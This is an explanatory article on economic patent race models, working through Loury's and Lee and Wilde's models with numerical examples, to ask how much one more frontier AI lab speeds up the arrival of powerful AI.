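# Patent race models and the effect of one more competitor on research speed in frontier AI

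## What a research race model is, and what one more competitor could do

A patent race is a contest in which several firms spend money on research towards the same discovery, and the first to succeed takes all or most of the reward. A patent lets its owner legally stop others from using an invention, so a firm that finishes a month late may earn nothing from years of work. *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* (Segal and Whinston, 2005) dates the mathematical models of such contests from *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980). Lee and Wilde changed one of Loury's assumptions and got the opposite answer on how firms react to a new rival.

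Patent race models grew out of a practical question about how many competitors an industry should have for inventions to arrive quickly. Antitrust agencies face this question when two research firms want to merge. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reports that US agencies challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited effects on innovation as a reason in 41 of them. Many people in frontier AI fear instead that the technology is arriving too fast. They want to know whether one more frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, makes it arrive even faster.

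### Schumpeter and Arrow

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that big firms with some power over their markets do much of the innovating. A firm will pay for research only if success brings profits that imitators cannot compete away at once. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive industry, because the monopolist already earns well from the old technology.

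Gilbert's survey analyzes both arguments using the same definition of the incentive to innovate, which is the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Suppose a new process would earn its sole owner $15 million a year and make the old process worthless. A monopolist who earns $10 million a year from the old process gains $5 million a year by inventing the new one. A firm in a competitive industry, where the old process yields no profit, gains the full $15 million. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect, because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had.

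Arrow's monopolist faces no threat from a newcomer, though, and Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that such a threat can reverse his ranking. Suppose the old process remains useful, and that a newcomer who patents the new one would earn $7 million a year while the old monopolist's profit drops to $3 million. The monopolist will outspend the newcomer, because it stands to lose $12 million a year by sharing the market, while the newcomer stands to gain only $7 million. That result assumes the biggest spender is certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum found in 1983 that Arrow's ranking returns when spending only improves the chance of winning and the new technology makes the old one obsolete.

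Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers Arrow's and Schumpeter's views compatible. Arrow's point concerns the sales a firm has before it innovates, and Schumpeter's concerns what the firm can keep afterwards. A new competitor may reduce both. It takes some of the incumbents' current profit, which leaves them less to lose by innovating, and it threatens to take some of the profit a future winner would have earned. Which effect is larger will differ by industry.

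### The race set-up

Race models add time to this picture. Each of *n* identical firms spends an amount *x* on research, which gives it a hazard rate *h(x)*, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that no firm has yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, the chance that the firm has succeeded by date *t* is 1 − e^(−*ht*). A lab with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year therefore has an 18 percent chance of success in its first year and, if no firm has succeeded by then, an 18 percent chance in its second. Loury assumes that the hazard rate is zero when spending is zero, and that returns to spending may increase at first but eventually diminish. The first firm to succeed wins a prize *V*, and the rest get nothing.

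The model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that only current spending counts, so a firm with ten years of research is no nearer to success than one that began yesterday. Gilbert calls this process "memory-less". The second is that each firm's luck is independent of the others'.

The chance that firm 1 has not succeeded by date *t* is e^(−*h*₁*t*), and the same formula holds for every other firm with its own hazard rate. Because the firms succeed independently, the chance that none has succeeded by then is the product of these terms, e^(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)*t*). This is also the formula for a single firm with hazard rate *H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ. The average wait until the first success is therefore 1/*H*, and firm 1's chance of succeeding first is *h*₁/*H*.

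Real labs are not independent, so adding up the hazard rates each would have alone can understate or overstate the speed of the field. When research results reach rivals without payment, which economists call a spillover, one lab's work raises another's hazard rate and the field moves faster than the sum implies. If every lab uses the same method and it doesn't work, they all fail together, and the sum is too high.

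Suppose a firm has hazard rate *h* and discounts future money at rate *r*, and let *a* be the sum of its rivals' hazard rates. A prize of *V* is then worth *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) to the firm, after weighting by the chance of winning and the delay. The firm's best response to *a* is the spending that maximizes this value minus its research costs. The race is in equilibrium when every firm's spending is a best response to everyone else's.

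An entrant raises *a* for each incumbent. With three labs at 0.2 a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, the race is worth 29 percent of the prize to each lab before costs. A fourth equal lab cuts that to 22 percent if nobody changes pace. The incumbents won't necessarily spend less as a result, and the models differ on whether they do. Even when the race is worth less to a firm, an extra dollar of research can bring a higher return than before, because a small delay is now more likely to lose it the prize.

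### Effort, speed and date

People arguing about competition and innovation tend to mix up each rival's effort, the field's total speed and the date of the first success, which can move in different directions. In Loury's model, each firm spends less when another enters, but the first success comes sooner because there are more firms.

Higher total research spending doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. Gilbert describes a 1980 model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in which nobody can patent the discovery. As more firms join, the industry spends more on research in total, but each firm achieves a smaller improvement, and much of the money is spent on duplicating the same discovery.

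When a field speeds up, the average wait for a breakthrough falls by a smaller percentage. If the total rate rises from 0.6 a year to 0.8, the field is a third faster, but the average wait shrinks by only a quarter. The date also depends on luck. At a total rate of 0.6 a year, the average wait is 20 months, but half of races end within 14 months and about one in twenty lasts more than five years. A single early or late breakthrough is therefore weak evidence of how fast the field was going.

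### The offset

One number, the offset, summarizes an entrant's effect on the field. It is the share of the entrant's own research speed that is lost because rivals slow down or leave, and it equals the drop in the rivals' combined hazard rate divided by the entrant's hazard rate. At an offset of 100 percent, the entrant only replaces work that others would have done. At zero, the rivals carry on as before, and if the offset is negative, they speed up.

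Again, three labs each work at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the total rate is 0.6 and the average wait is 20 months. A fourth lab then joins, and all four end up at the same pace.

| What the three incumbents do | Hazard rate of each of the four labs | Total | Average wait | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease off until the total is back where it was | 0.15 | 0.60 | 20 months | 100% |
| Ease off a little | 0.18 | 0.72 | 16.7 months | 33% |
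| Do not react | 0.20 | 0.80 | 15 months | 0% |
| Push harder | 0.24 | 0.96 | 12.5 months | −50% |

In the last row, the incumbents' combined speed rises from 0.6 to 0.72. That increase of 0.12 is half of the entrant's 0.24, hence the minus 50 percent. In the second row, every incumbent slows down, but the first success still comes more than three months earlier on average. This causes confusion because a person inside any of those labs could truthfully report that the new rival had slowed their work. For complete replacement, the incumbents would have to lose much more speed. Either each must give up a quarter of its speed, or one must close while the newcomer runs at 0.2.

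### Why the offset matters for AI

A familiar defence of joining the AI race is that others would build the same systems anyway. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a strong version, in which the winner takes all, nobody can pause, and any treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. This defence makes two claims. One is that somebody will eventually succeed, which is true in a race model at any offset as long as the field's hazard rate is positive. IPdigIT (2014), a blog on intellectual property, frames the underlying issue as whether ideas are scarce or whether someone else would have had them, and race models assume the second.

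The other claim, that the lab's entry changes nothing, requires an offset near 100 percent. Shapiro points out that a firm that develops a product before others do so independently contributes only the value of having it earlier. By the same reasoning, if the product is dangerous, the entrant is responsible for how many months sooner the danger arrives. In the example, that is five months if rivals do not react and seven and a half if they push harder. Even with a complete offset, entry changes who is likely to win, because each incumbent's chance falls from one in three to one in four. A lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can therefore defend its entry on grounds other than speed, but it needs evidence that it is more careful.

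The same calculation applies when a lab stops. If one of four labs working at 0.2 a year pauses and the other three do not react, the average wait grows from 15 months to 20. To cancel the pause entirely, the other three would each have to work a third faster. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and who ask governments and rivals for restraint across the whole field. Their pessimism about a lone pause is justified to the extent that the remaining labs speed up to offset it.

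The effect of one more competitor also depends on whether the labs are in a race in the economist's sense. *AI as a Trojan horse race* distinguishes a situation in which many people are building AI very fast from a game in which going fast is the best selfish move. A lab may hurry even when speed is not its best response, because its managers misjudge the prize or assume that rivals will never slow down. Its reaction to an entrant then need not follow any of the formulas.

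Most competition in frontier AI is not over a patent, so the prize in the model has to be something else. Patents give weak protection in many ordinary industries too, as Gilbert notes, and firms there rely on secrecy, a head start, or complementary investments large enough to deter imitators. In AI the closest equivalents are unpublished training methods, a few months' lead with customers, and the data centres a latecomer would have to pay for. The value of such a lead is disputed. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, that knowledge leaks to rivals quickly, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover hold its market. At the other extreme is the idea, examined in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's 2014 term for a lead large enough for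 complete world domination. In the formulas, these are disagreements about the size of *V* and whether the runner-up gets nothing.

The lack of a finish line that Lawfare describes also limits how well the older models apply to AI. Segal and Whinston observe that those models mostly cover a single race, or at most a finite sequence of races. AI labs, however, release one model after another. For AI, it is best to treat "success" as a definite milestone, such as the first system able to do a given job, and to ask how an entrant changes the date it is reached.

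### Four views of the added competitor

Gilbert concludes that none of economic theory's many predictions about competition and innovation holds under all conditions, so the task is to find the model that fits the market being studied. There are four main views on how one more competitor affects research speed.

- Rivals ease off. In Loury's model, where firms commit their research money at the start, part of the entrant's speed is lost again. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz went further in 1987 with a model in which the number of firms makes no difference to how much a market innovates, though Iidaka (2000), in *A Note on the ‘Invariance of Market Innovation’*, disputes their claim that the result holds widely.
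- Every rival pushes harder. Lee and Wilde have firms pay for research month by month until somebody wins, and the offset turns negative.
- The effect depends on how close the rivals are. Firms with equal technology may fight hard, while a leader can ignore an entrant that starts far enough behind.
- A shared danger changes the answer. In models from 2026 written for frontier AI, a catastrophe would hit every lab, whichever one caused it, so each lab has to weigh a loss that it can suffer without winning the race.

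## The view that rivals ease off when another firm enters

Loury circulated the model behind this view as a working paper in 1976 and published it in 1979. In the model, each firm sets its whole research budget at the start of the race and pays it no matter who wins or when. Economists call this committed spending. A new rival lowers the income each firm can expect from its budget but not the cost of that budget. If the race already has at least two firms, each one's best response to another entrant is to choose a smaller budget.

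In Loury's model, rivals cut their research when another firm enters, but by less than the entrant adds, so the field still moves faster. The cuts fully offset the entrant's research only under a further assumption, usually that firms join and leave the race until another entrant would expect to lose money.

### Loury's derivation

The formula for what a race is worth to a firm comes from three terms. With rivals' hazard rates adding up to *a*, the chance that nobody has succeeded by date *t* is e^(−(*a*+*h*)*t*). The firm's chance of succeeding in the next short interval d*t* is then *h* d*t*, and a prize *V* received at that date is worth *V*e^(−*rt*) today. Multiplying the three and adding up over all dates gives:

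∫ *V h* e^(−(*a*+*h*+*r*)*t*) d*t* = *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

The firm's payoff is this value minus its research budget *x*. (Loury treats the prize as a yearly income and so writes *V*/*r* in place of *V*.) The discount rate appears in the formula where a rival's hazard rate would, so impatience affects the firm's payoff in the same way as one more competitor.

The firm keeps adding to its budget until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar. This is the first-order condition:

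*V* · *h*′(*x*) · (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*)² = 1

Here *h*′(*x*) is the speed that one more dollar buys, and the fraction measures how much a little extra speed raises the firm's expected share of the prize. As *a* grows, the fraction rises while *a* + *r* is less than *h*, and falls after that. A firm whose speed exceeds its rivals' combined speed plus the discount rate will therefore spend more when they speed up, while a slower firm will ease off.

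Loury's firms are identical, so in equilibrium they all choose the same speed, *h*, and *a* = (*n* − 1)*h*. With two or more firms, *a* is at least *h*, so *a* + *r* is greater than *h*. Each firm therefore responds to more rivalry by reducing its effort.

Suppose the prize is 10, the discount rate is 0.1, and each firm has a hazard rate of 1. For a firm with no rivals, a little extra speed is worth 0.83 per unit, because the firm is nearly sure of the prize anyway and only gets it slightly earlier. With one rival, extra speed is worth 2.49, because it also raises the firm's chance of winning. With two, three and four rivals, the value falls to 2.19, 1.84 and 1.58, because the extra effort more often goes into a race that another firm wins.

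### A worked example

Let the hazard rate be the square root of spending, so that a firm has to quadruple its budget to double its speed. Running at speed *h* then costs *h*², and the last bit of speed costs 2*h* per unit. With a prize of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1, the equilibrium speed for *n* firms solves

10 · ((*n* − 1)*h* + 0.1) = 2*h* · (*nh* + 0.1)²

Solving this for one to five firms gives the following results. The prize and spending are in the same arbitrary money units, and the waiting times are not forecasts for any real technology.

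| Firms | Hazard rate of each | Total | Average wait | Offset of the newest firm | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 16.5 months | – | 8.26 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 2.23 | 5.4 months | −35% | 3.54 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 3.14 | 3.8 months | 14% | 2.14 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 3.1 months | 27% | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 4.43 | 2.7 months | 33% | 1.17 |

In Loury's model, a second firm makes the first one work harder. A lone firm hurries only because it discounts future profits, and a discount rate of 10 percent puts little pressure on it, so adding a second firm raises its speed by about half. The model therefore does not predict that competition always slows a firm down. If one AI lab were faster than all the others combined, the model would predict that it speeds up when the others do.

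From the second firm on, each new entrant lowers the effort of the firms already racing. When a fourth firm joins, each of the three incumbents cuts its speed by about 8 percent. Together, these cuts offset 27 percent of the newcomer's speed. On average, the first success comes about three weeks sooner, compared with about four weeks if the incumbents had kept their pace and the newcomer had matched it.

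Total effort has to rise in this example, and a method that *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) takes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten helps explain why. The method treats each firm's best effort as a function of the total effort of all firms, including its own. In the example, a firm that expects a total of 3.14 has a best effort of 1.05. Four such firms would produce 4.18, so the total cannot stay at 3.14 once a fourth has joined. If all four expected 4.18, each would choose only 0.92, and the total would be 3.67. The firms' combined effort equals the total they expect at 3.84.

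Loury proves the general result under the stability condition that when one firm does a little more research, the others cut back only slightly. Anderson and his co-authors use assumptions about payoffs to derive a similar limit, that a firm may do less research when its rivals collectively do more, but never so much less that total research falls.

### How large the offset can get

In the example, the fourth firm raises the field's spending by 12 percent and its speed by 22 percent. Four firms spending 0.92 each make faster progress than three spending 1.09 each, because each firm's returns diminish and a newcomer's first dollars add more speed than extra spending by an existing firm. This assumption may overstate the entrant's effect, since a new AI lab may have to spend heavily before it gets any useful results. Loury allows for this by letting returns increase at low levels of spending.

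The offset depends largely on how fast returns diminish. If returns did not diminish, so that speed was exactly proportional to spending, the fourth firm's offset in the example would be 56 percent instead of 27. It would keep rising as more firms joined, reaching 89 percent for the eleventh. With the square-root rule, the offset never rises above 50 percent, however many firms join.

Rivals that merely trim their budgets can therefore nearly cancel an entrant's effect on research speed only if there are many of them and their returns hardly diminish. With only a few labs, Loury's model supports the weaker claim that an added lab speeds up research noticeably less than its own effort suggests. Even this claim assumes that labs commit their spending in advance. The assumption suits a lab that has signed for its data centres and chips years ahead. It suits salaries and computing bills less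 well, since a lab can stop paying those when the race ends. When such running costs dominate, incumbents respond to an entrant by spending more.

In *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* (1987), Sah and Stiglitz find that rivals cut their research by as much as a new firm adds. In their model, the number of firms is fixed in advance, each firm can run several independent projects at once, and competition is so fierce that a success is worth nothing if a rival succeeds too. One more project therefore pays off only if every other project fails, including the firm's own. The total number of projects worth running depends on their cost and the prize, so a new firm takes over projects that others would have run. The assumption that two successful firms both earn nothing hardly fits a market where several AI labs sell similar models to paying customers.

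### The number of rivals and how similar their products are

Loury's conclusion about effort per firm doesn't depend entirely on a winner taking everything. In 2008, the economist Xavier Vives examined spending on lowering production costs in models where every firm can improve and sell at the same time. He found that adding firms tends to reduce what each one spends. A cheaper process is worth more to a firm that sells more units, and an extra competitor leaves each firm with fewer sales to spread the research cost over.

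Vives also found that firms spend more on research when their products are closer substitutes, provided the total market does not shrink. If customers switch easily, a small improvement wins many of them from rivals. Adding a firm and making products closer substitutes are both commonly called "more competition", but they have opposite effects on how much each firm spends.

A new AI lab may both add to the number of sellers and make it easier for customers to switch between them. A fourth lab with a specialised product mostly has the first effect. If its model can substitute for the others, it also has the second, and the incumbents may spend more on research despite their smaller market shares. Counting labs is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

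### Free entry

Loury also asked how many firms would join the race. If returns diminish from the first dollar, each firm expects a profit no matter how many others there are, so entry never stops. If returns increase at first, entry stops at a finite number of firms, each too small to work at its most efficient scale. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, similarly finds that across a wide range of models with identical firms, profit per firm falls as the number of firms grows, and economies of scale help determine how many can survive.

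The square-root rule has no such economies, so suppose instead that joining the race costs a fixed 1.8 on top of the research budget. With three firms, each has a payoff of 2.14 and keeps 0.34 after paying to enter. With four, each has a payoff of 1.52 and loses 0.28 after the same cost. Three firms will therefore join, and a fourth that cares about profit will stay out.

Suppose a fourth lab has decided to enter regardless of profit, perhaps because its backers have other reasons to want it in the race. If the other three labs also join, they all lose money, so one of those three stays out. The three labs that remain each run at 1.05, and the total is again 3.14. The newcomer's offset is 100 percent, even though the two incumbents that stay have not changed their pace.

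Etro (2004), in *Innovation by Leaders*, proves a result of this kind for a leading firm that commits to its research before the others decide whether to join. Each follower that joins invests the same amount whatever the leader does. The leader's research changes only the number of followers, and the field's total hazard rate stays the same. This complete replacement occurs with both running and committed spending.

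*Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* (2014), an earlier version of Anderson and his co-authors' work, applies the following reasoning to many markets. The faster the whole field goes, the less a marginal firm, one that is just indifferent between joining and staying out, can earn, even if it plays perfectly. Exactly one total speed leaves this firm with zero profit after the entry cost. Firms join if the field is slower than that and stay out if it is faster. In the example, this speed is 3.48, which would take about three and a half labs.

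Under these conditions, several policies have no long-run effect on the total rate of innovation. When some firms cooperate on research, more outsiders join the race and the rate stays the same. A research subsidy for selected firms raises the rate at first, but in the long run it only reduces the number of unsubsidised firms. By the same logic, if a careful AI lab could join without speeding up the field, it could also pause without slowing it down, because a marginal lab would take its place.

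### When replacement is incomplete

The result depends on at least one marginal firm being in the race both before and after the change. Anderson and his co-authors also assume that all marginal firms face the same entry cost. When entry costs differ, a more aggressive firm still pushes some others out, but the total rises.

Suppose instead that the three incumbents in the example could each join for 1.4, because they already have staff and customers, while a newcomer has to pay 1.8. A fourth lab that enters anyway loses 0.28. Each incumbent still has a payoff of 1.52, which covers its cost of 1.4, so all three stay. The offset drops from 100 percent to 27 percent, the same as in Loury's model with a fixed set of firms.

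A lab cannot recover its entry cost by leaving a race, so a loss on that investment is no reason to quit. An entrant that arrives mid-race is therefore unlikely to drive anyone out of that race. It can discourage labs from paying to enter the next one, so complete replacement may take a generation of models or more to appear.

Etro warns that his results are good approximations only when there are many firms, which requires small fixed costs. With few firms, the field cannot settle at exactly the speed that leaves the marginal firm with zero profit, because the number of firms must be a whole number. Anderson and his co-authors show that when firms ease off in response to rivals, the field's speed can lie anywhere between the zero-profit speed and that speed minus one firm's contribution. In the example, the range is 2.47 to 3.48. The theory therefore fixes the field's speed only to within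 about one lab's contribution, which is as large as the effect in dispute.

In Etro's models, a newcomer earns money only if it wins the race, although he also covers a case where the old leader keeps some profit after losing. *Innovation by leaders without winner-take-all* argues that his predictions may change when firms share the reward. Rewards could be shared in AI, where a lab that reaches a milestone second can often still sell its version.

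### The replacement argument in AI

Lab leaders often say that no single company can prevent the arrival of powerful AI. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay about the dangers of the technology his company builds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his belief that humanity is entering a rite of passage that will be "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Quartz, the essay also calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Quartz adds that Amodei is himself helping to lead this gold rush.

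Even if the technology is bound to arrive, rivals easing off could offset any amount of the speed-up from a new lab. Anthropic, or any other lab, leaves the date of arrival unchanged only if the other labs would have gone faster without it, or if another lab would have existed in its place.

The remark about money supports the argument better because it concerns the size of the prize. If the prize in the example doubles from 10 to 20 and the entry cost stays at 1.8, the race has room for six labs instead of three. While people expect the prize to keep growing, there will be room for new labs, and if one founder declines to start one, somebody else may soon do so. In this version of the argument, the new lab takes the place of a future lab rather than pushing out an incumbent.

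This is the strongest economic case for replacement in AI, and it can hold even though frontier research is expensive. Free entry means that anyone who expects to profit can join, which is possible even when the entry cost is enormous, as long as investors will pay it. High cost does weaken the case in practice. It keeps the number of labs small, so each one is a large part of the total, and it narrows the pool of people who could start another lab on equal terms. The next team in line may have less money, less experience or a later start, in which case the lab that enters first brings the technology forward by however much later the next team would have delivered it.

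For a full offset, the lab that is kept out would also have to be about as fast as the one that enters. If a well-funded lab with a research speed of 1.05 keeps out one that would have managed only 0.5, the offset is only about 48 percent, even if no other lab reacts. A lab whose founders joined because they thought they could do the work better than others would have trouble claiming a full offset, because the more exceptional its researchers are, the less plausible it is that an equally fast lab would have taken its place.

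The free-entry argument therefore needs evidence about particular labs and investors. Anyone who claims a lab only replaced work that others would have done should be able to name a competitor that closed or stayed out because of that lab, or a team that had the money and people to start a competing one.

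## The view that every rival pushes harder

Lee and Wilde's 1980 model keeps Loury's race and changes only when the firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed sum *F* to join and then spends *x* a year until one of the firms succeeds. Economists usually call this running spending a flow cost. Starting from a given set of firms, each one's best response to another entrant is now to spend more. The offset becomes negative, so the field speeds up by more than the entrant's own contribution.

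### Lee and Wilde's derivation

The expected reward is the same as before, *Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*), but the expected cost now depends on how long the race lasts. Weighting the spending at each date by the chance that the race is still going, discounting it and adding up over all dates gives:

∫ *x* e^(−(*a*+*h*+*r*)*t*) d*t* = *x*/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

The firm's payoff is therefore:

(*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*

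Let *W* stand for the fraction, which is the value of being in the race once the firm has paid to join. The first-order condition is then:

*h*′(*x*) · (*V* − *W*) = 1

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives an equivalent rule. A firm should add speed until the last unit costs *V* − *W*, where *V* is the prize and *W* is the value of still being in the race, which the firm gives up when it succeeds. An entrant lowers *W* because a rival is now more likely to finish first. Success then brings a larger net gain, so the firm adds more speed.

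A new rival lowers each incumbent's chance of winning in both models. Suppose three labs each have a hazard rate of 4 a year, a fourth joins at the same speed, and nobody changes pace. Each incumbent's expected reward falls by about a quarter. With committed spending, its costs stay the same, so it cuts its budget. With running spending, its expected costs also fall by about a quarter, because the race will probably end sooner. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, attributes the disagreement with Loury to this difference and considers running costs more realistic, since a firm can stop its research once a rival holds the patent.

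Lee and Wilde's result requires diminishing returns at the level of spending a firm chooses, a condition met by any firm that at least breaks even. Two of Loury's other conclusions still hold in their model. Each firm spends more on research than would be best for society, and free entry brings in too many firms.

### The same example with running spending

With the same square-root rule, prize and discount rate, but with *h*² now a yearly cost, the first-order condition becomes 2*h* = 10 − *W*, and the equilibrium speed for *n* firms solves

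(2*n* − 1)*h*² − (10(*n* − 1) − 0.2)*h* − 1 = 0

| Firms | Hazard rate of each | Total | Average wait | Offset of the newest firm | Payoff of each before the joining cost | Expected total spending of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 13.3 months | – | 8.19 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 3.37 | 6.73 | 1.8 months | −73% | 3.27 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 4.01 | 12.03 | 1.0 months | −32% | 1.98 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4.29 | 17.16 | 0.7 months | −20% | 1.42 | 1.07 |
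| 5 | 4.45 | 22.24 | 0.5 months | −14% | 1.11 | 0.89 |

These speeds are several times those in Loury's version, but the levels are not comparable. In Loury's version, a committed budget of 1 buys a hazard rate of 1 for as long as the race lasts. Here, that hazard rate costs 1 per year, so a firm pays only a twelfth of that if the race ends after a month. The useful comparison is how the speeds in each model change when a firm joins.

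When the fourth firm joins, each of the three incumbents speeds up from 4.01 to 4.29. Their combined gain is 0.84, or about 20 percent of the newcomer's own speed. The field becomes 43 percent faster, compared with 22 percent in Loury's model and a third if the incumbents had not reacted. In both models a fourth firm brings the first success forward, but the speedup is about twice as large in this one as in Loury's.

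Even here, most of the gain comes from the newcomer's own work. The average wait falls from about 30 days to 21. If all four firms had run at the old pace of 4.01, the wait would have fallen to about 23 days, so the extra effort accounts for only a day and a half of the nine days saved.

Each further rival makes the existing firms speed up by less. A firm that chooses to stay in the race cannot expect to lose by it, so no firm pays more than the full prize of 10 for its last unit of speed, which caps each firm's speed at 5. With ten firms, each runs at 4.74, and the tenth firm's entry raises the combined speed of the other nine by only about 6 percent of its own speed. Total speed still rises without limit, because every newcomer adds nearly 5. With many firms, the model's prediction is therefore close to that of a model in which rivals don't react at all.

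The extra push also requires that the new lab displace no other firm. With the earlier joining cost of 1.8, there is again room for exactly three firms. If a fourth lab enters regardless of profit before the others have paid to join, it keeps one of them out, so the total stays at three and the offset is 100 percent.

Pushing harder here means spending more per year. Vickers warns that calling the two models' results opposite is misleading, since one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. A firm's expected total spending can fall as rivals join, because the race ends sooner. In the example, it falls from 1.33 to 1.07 when the fourth firm joins, while yearly spending rises by 14 percent. An AI lab's annual research budget could therefore grow while its expected total spending to reach a particular milestone shrinks.

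### When firms pay in both ways

Most firms pay for some of their research in advance and for the rest as they go. Vickers models a firm that does both, buying equipment at the start and paying researchers until somebody wins. Under some simplifying assumptions, another rival can either raise both kinds of spending or lower both.

In the example, a little committed spending is enough to stop firms from speeding up when a fourth or fifth competitor enters. Suppose each firm pays its running costs as before, plus a sum at the start equal to one twentieth of its yearly research bill. Each firm's speed is then 2.52 with two firms, 2.69 with three, 2.66 with four and 2.58 with five. Because the race is short, the advance payment makes up about 30 percent of what each of three firms expects to spend. When a fourth firm enters, the incumbents slow down only slightly, offsetting about 4 percent of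 the speed it adds.

Large AI labs also have both kinds of cost. Whether a new rival makes them speed up or slow down depends on how much they can still change when it appears, and that depends on their actual contracts and behaviour.

### Effort that varies over time, and copying

In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm chooses one rate of spending and keeps to it. Reinganum let firms choose a new rate at every moment. In her model, a firm's chance of success at any time depends on how fast it is accumulating knowledge, and all firms give up if none has succeeded by a fixed date. The winner receives a reward, and the losers may receive a smaller one by copying the winner, instantly and at no cost.

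If the winner's protection is perfect, so that imitators earn nothing, one more rival raises every firm's effort at every moment before the final date. Each firm's effort also rises as that date approaches. A firm could base its effort on how much it and its rivals have already learned, but in equilibrium it considers only the date, because past knowledge does not improve anyone's current chance of success.

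Vickers traced the rising effort mainly to an odd assumption in Reinganum's model, which discounts research costs but not the prize, so research gets cheaper relative to the prize as time passes. When he discounted both and moved the final date infinitely far away, effort became constant and matched Lee and Wilde's solution for the same cost function. The freedom to change pace then makes no difference, because if nobody has succeeded by tomorrow, the race will look exactly as it does today. Reinganum's model therefore adds little independent support for the view that rivals push harder, since without the odd discounting it is nearly the same as Lee and Wilde's.

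Reinganum's results on copying are more useful for AI, where a patent seldom protects the winner. Without that protection, an extra rival lowers each firm's reward as well as its chance of winning, because more firms divide the market afterwards. Reinganum shows that the extra rival can either raise or lower research effort. In her example, imitators earn as much as the inventor, and each of *n* firms receives 4*P*/(*n* + 1)², where *P* is what a patent on the innovation would be worth. A fourth firm cuts each firm's reward by 36 percent, from 0.25*P* to 0.16*P*, and every firm does less research at every date. They all still do some research, because none can be sure that a rival will succeed before the final date.

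### Gain from winning and loss from a rival's win

In the models so far, a losing firm receives nothing. An incumbent with a product on the market must also consider how a rival's success would affect its current income. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) extends Lee and Wilde's model to a race between two firms in which the outcome depends on two forces. The profit incentive is what a firm gains by innovating, compared with carrying on as it is. The competitive threat is how much better off the firm is if it wins than if a rival wins.

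Both forces fit into the earlier formula. Let the firm earn π a year while the race lasts, and let *L* be the value of what it keeps if a rival wins. Being in the race is then worth

*W* = (*Vh* + *La* + π − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*)

The firm still chooses its speed so that the last unit costs *V* − *W*. Faster rivals move *W* towards *L* because they make the firm more likely to lose the race. If losing would leave the firm worse off than it is while the race continues (*L* < *W*), an entrant lowers *W* and the incumbent speeds up. If *L* is above *W*, which can happen when losers copy the winner cheaply, an entrant raises *W* and the incumbent slows down.

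Suppose an incumbent earns 0.5 a year from its present product, and the prize is still 10. With no rival, it researches at a speed of only 0.61, because success would replace income it already has. Now suppose a rival enters with a speed of 1. If losing would leave the incumbent with nothing, it speeds up to 2.32, nearly four times its old speed. If it could copy the rival's discovery and keep a business worth 9, it slows to 0.55. The rival's entry leaves its speed unchanged if losing would leave it with 8.77.

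The profit incentive alone gives a firm no reason to react to an entrant, because the gain from winning, over its present income, is the same whether or not anyone else is trying. Rivals matter because they may win the prize and take some of that income. An AI lab therefore has less reason to hurry if it expects to match any rival's release within a few months than if it expects to lose its customers for good. If a lab expects customers to leave quickly for a better model and not return, an entrant can make it race for a prize it would otherwise have pursued slowly.

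### What the view takes for granted

All the firms know the size of the prize, and it stays the same when another firm enters. The prediction that incumbents speed up is sensitive to the prize staying the same. In the example with three firms, a fourth raises each one's speed by 7 percent, but if its arrival also cut the prize from 10 to 9.35, the incumbents would not speed up. A drop of that size is plausible, because Gilbert points out that without exclusive rights, each firm's benefit from an invention is likely to shrink as more firms compete. An entrant could also make the incumbents speed up by leading them to think that the prize is larger, for instance by attracting investors who had ignored the field.

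Firms in the model can also raise their spending whenever they like. To reach their new pace, the incumbents need 14 percent more money each year after a fourth firm arrives, and 42 percent more after a third firm arrives. A lab that cannot raise the money, or cannot buy more chips with it, keeps its old pace, and the offset is zero. Schroth and Szalay's *Cash breeds Success* studies how cash constraints change an incumbent's and an entrant's chances of winning a patent race.

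Treating the firms as identical is a larger simplification. In the formulas, an incumbent reacts to its rivals' combined speed, so a weak entrant has little effect. If the fourth firm ran at only 0.5, each of the three incumbents would speed up from 4.01 to 4.06, and the whole field would go about 5 percent faster. Leaders and challengers may also react differently. Gilbert describes a 1985 model by Reinganum in which each innovation makes the last one obsolete and the current leader invests less than any of its challengers. *Endogenous Market Structures and Innovation by Leaders*, by Czarnitzki, Etro and Kraft, derives a different pattern, in which the threat of entry makes the average firm invest less and the established leader invest more. The paper reports survey data from German manufacturing firms that match this prediction. A new rival may therefore push the leader harder without pushing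 most firms in the industry harder.

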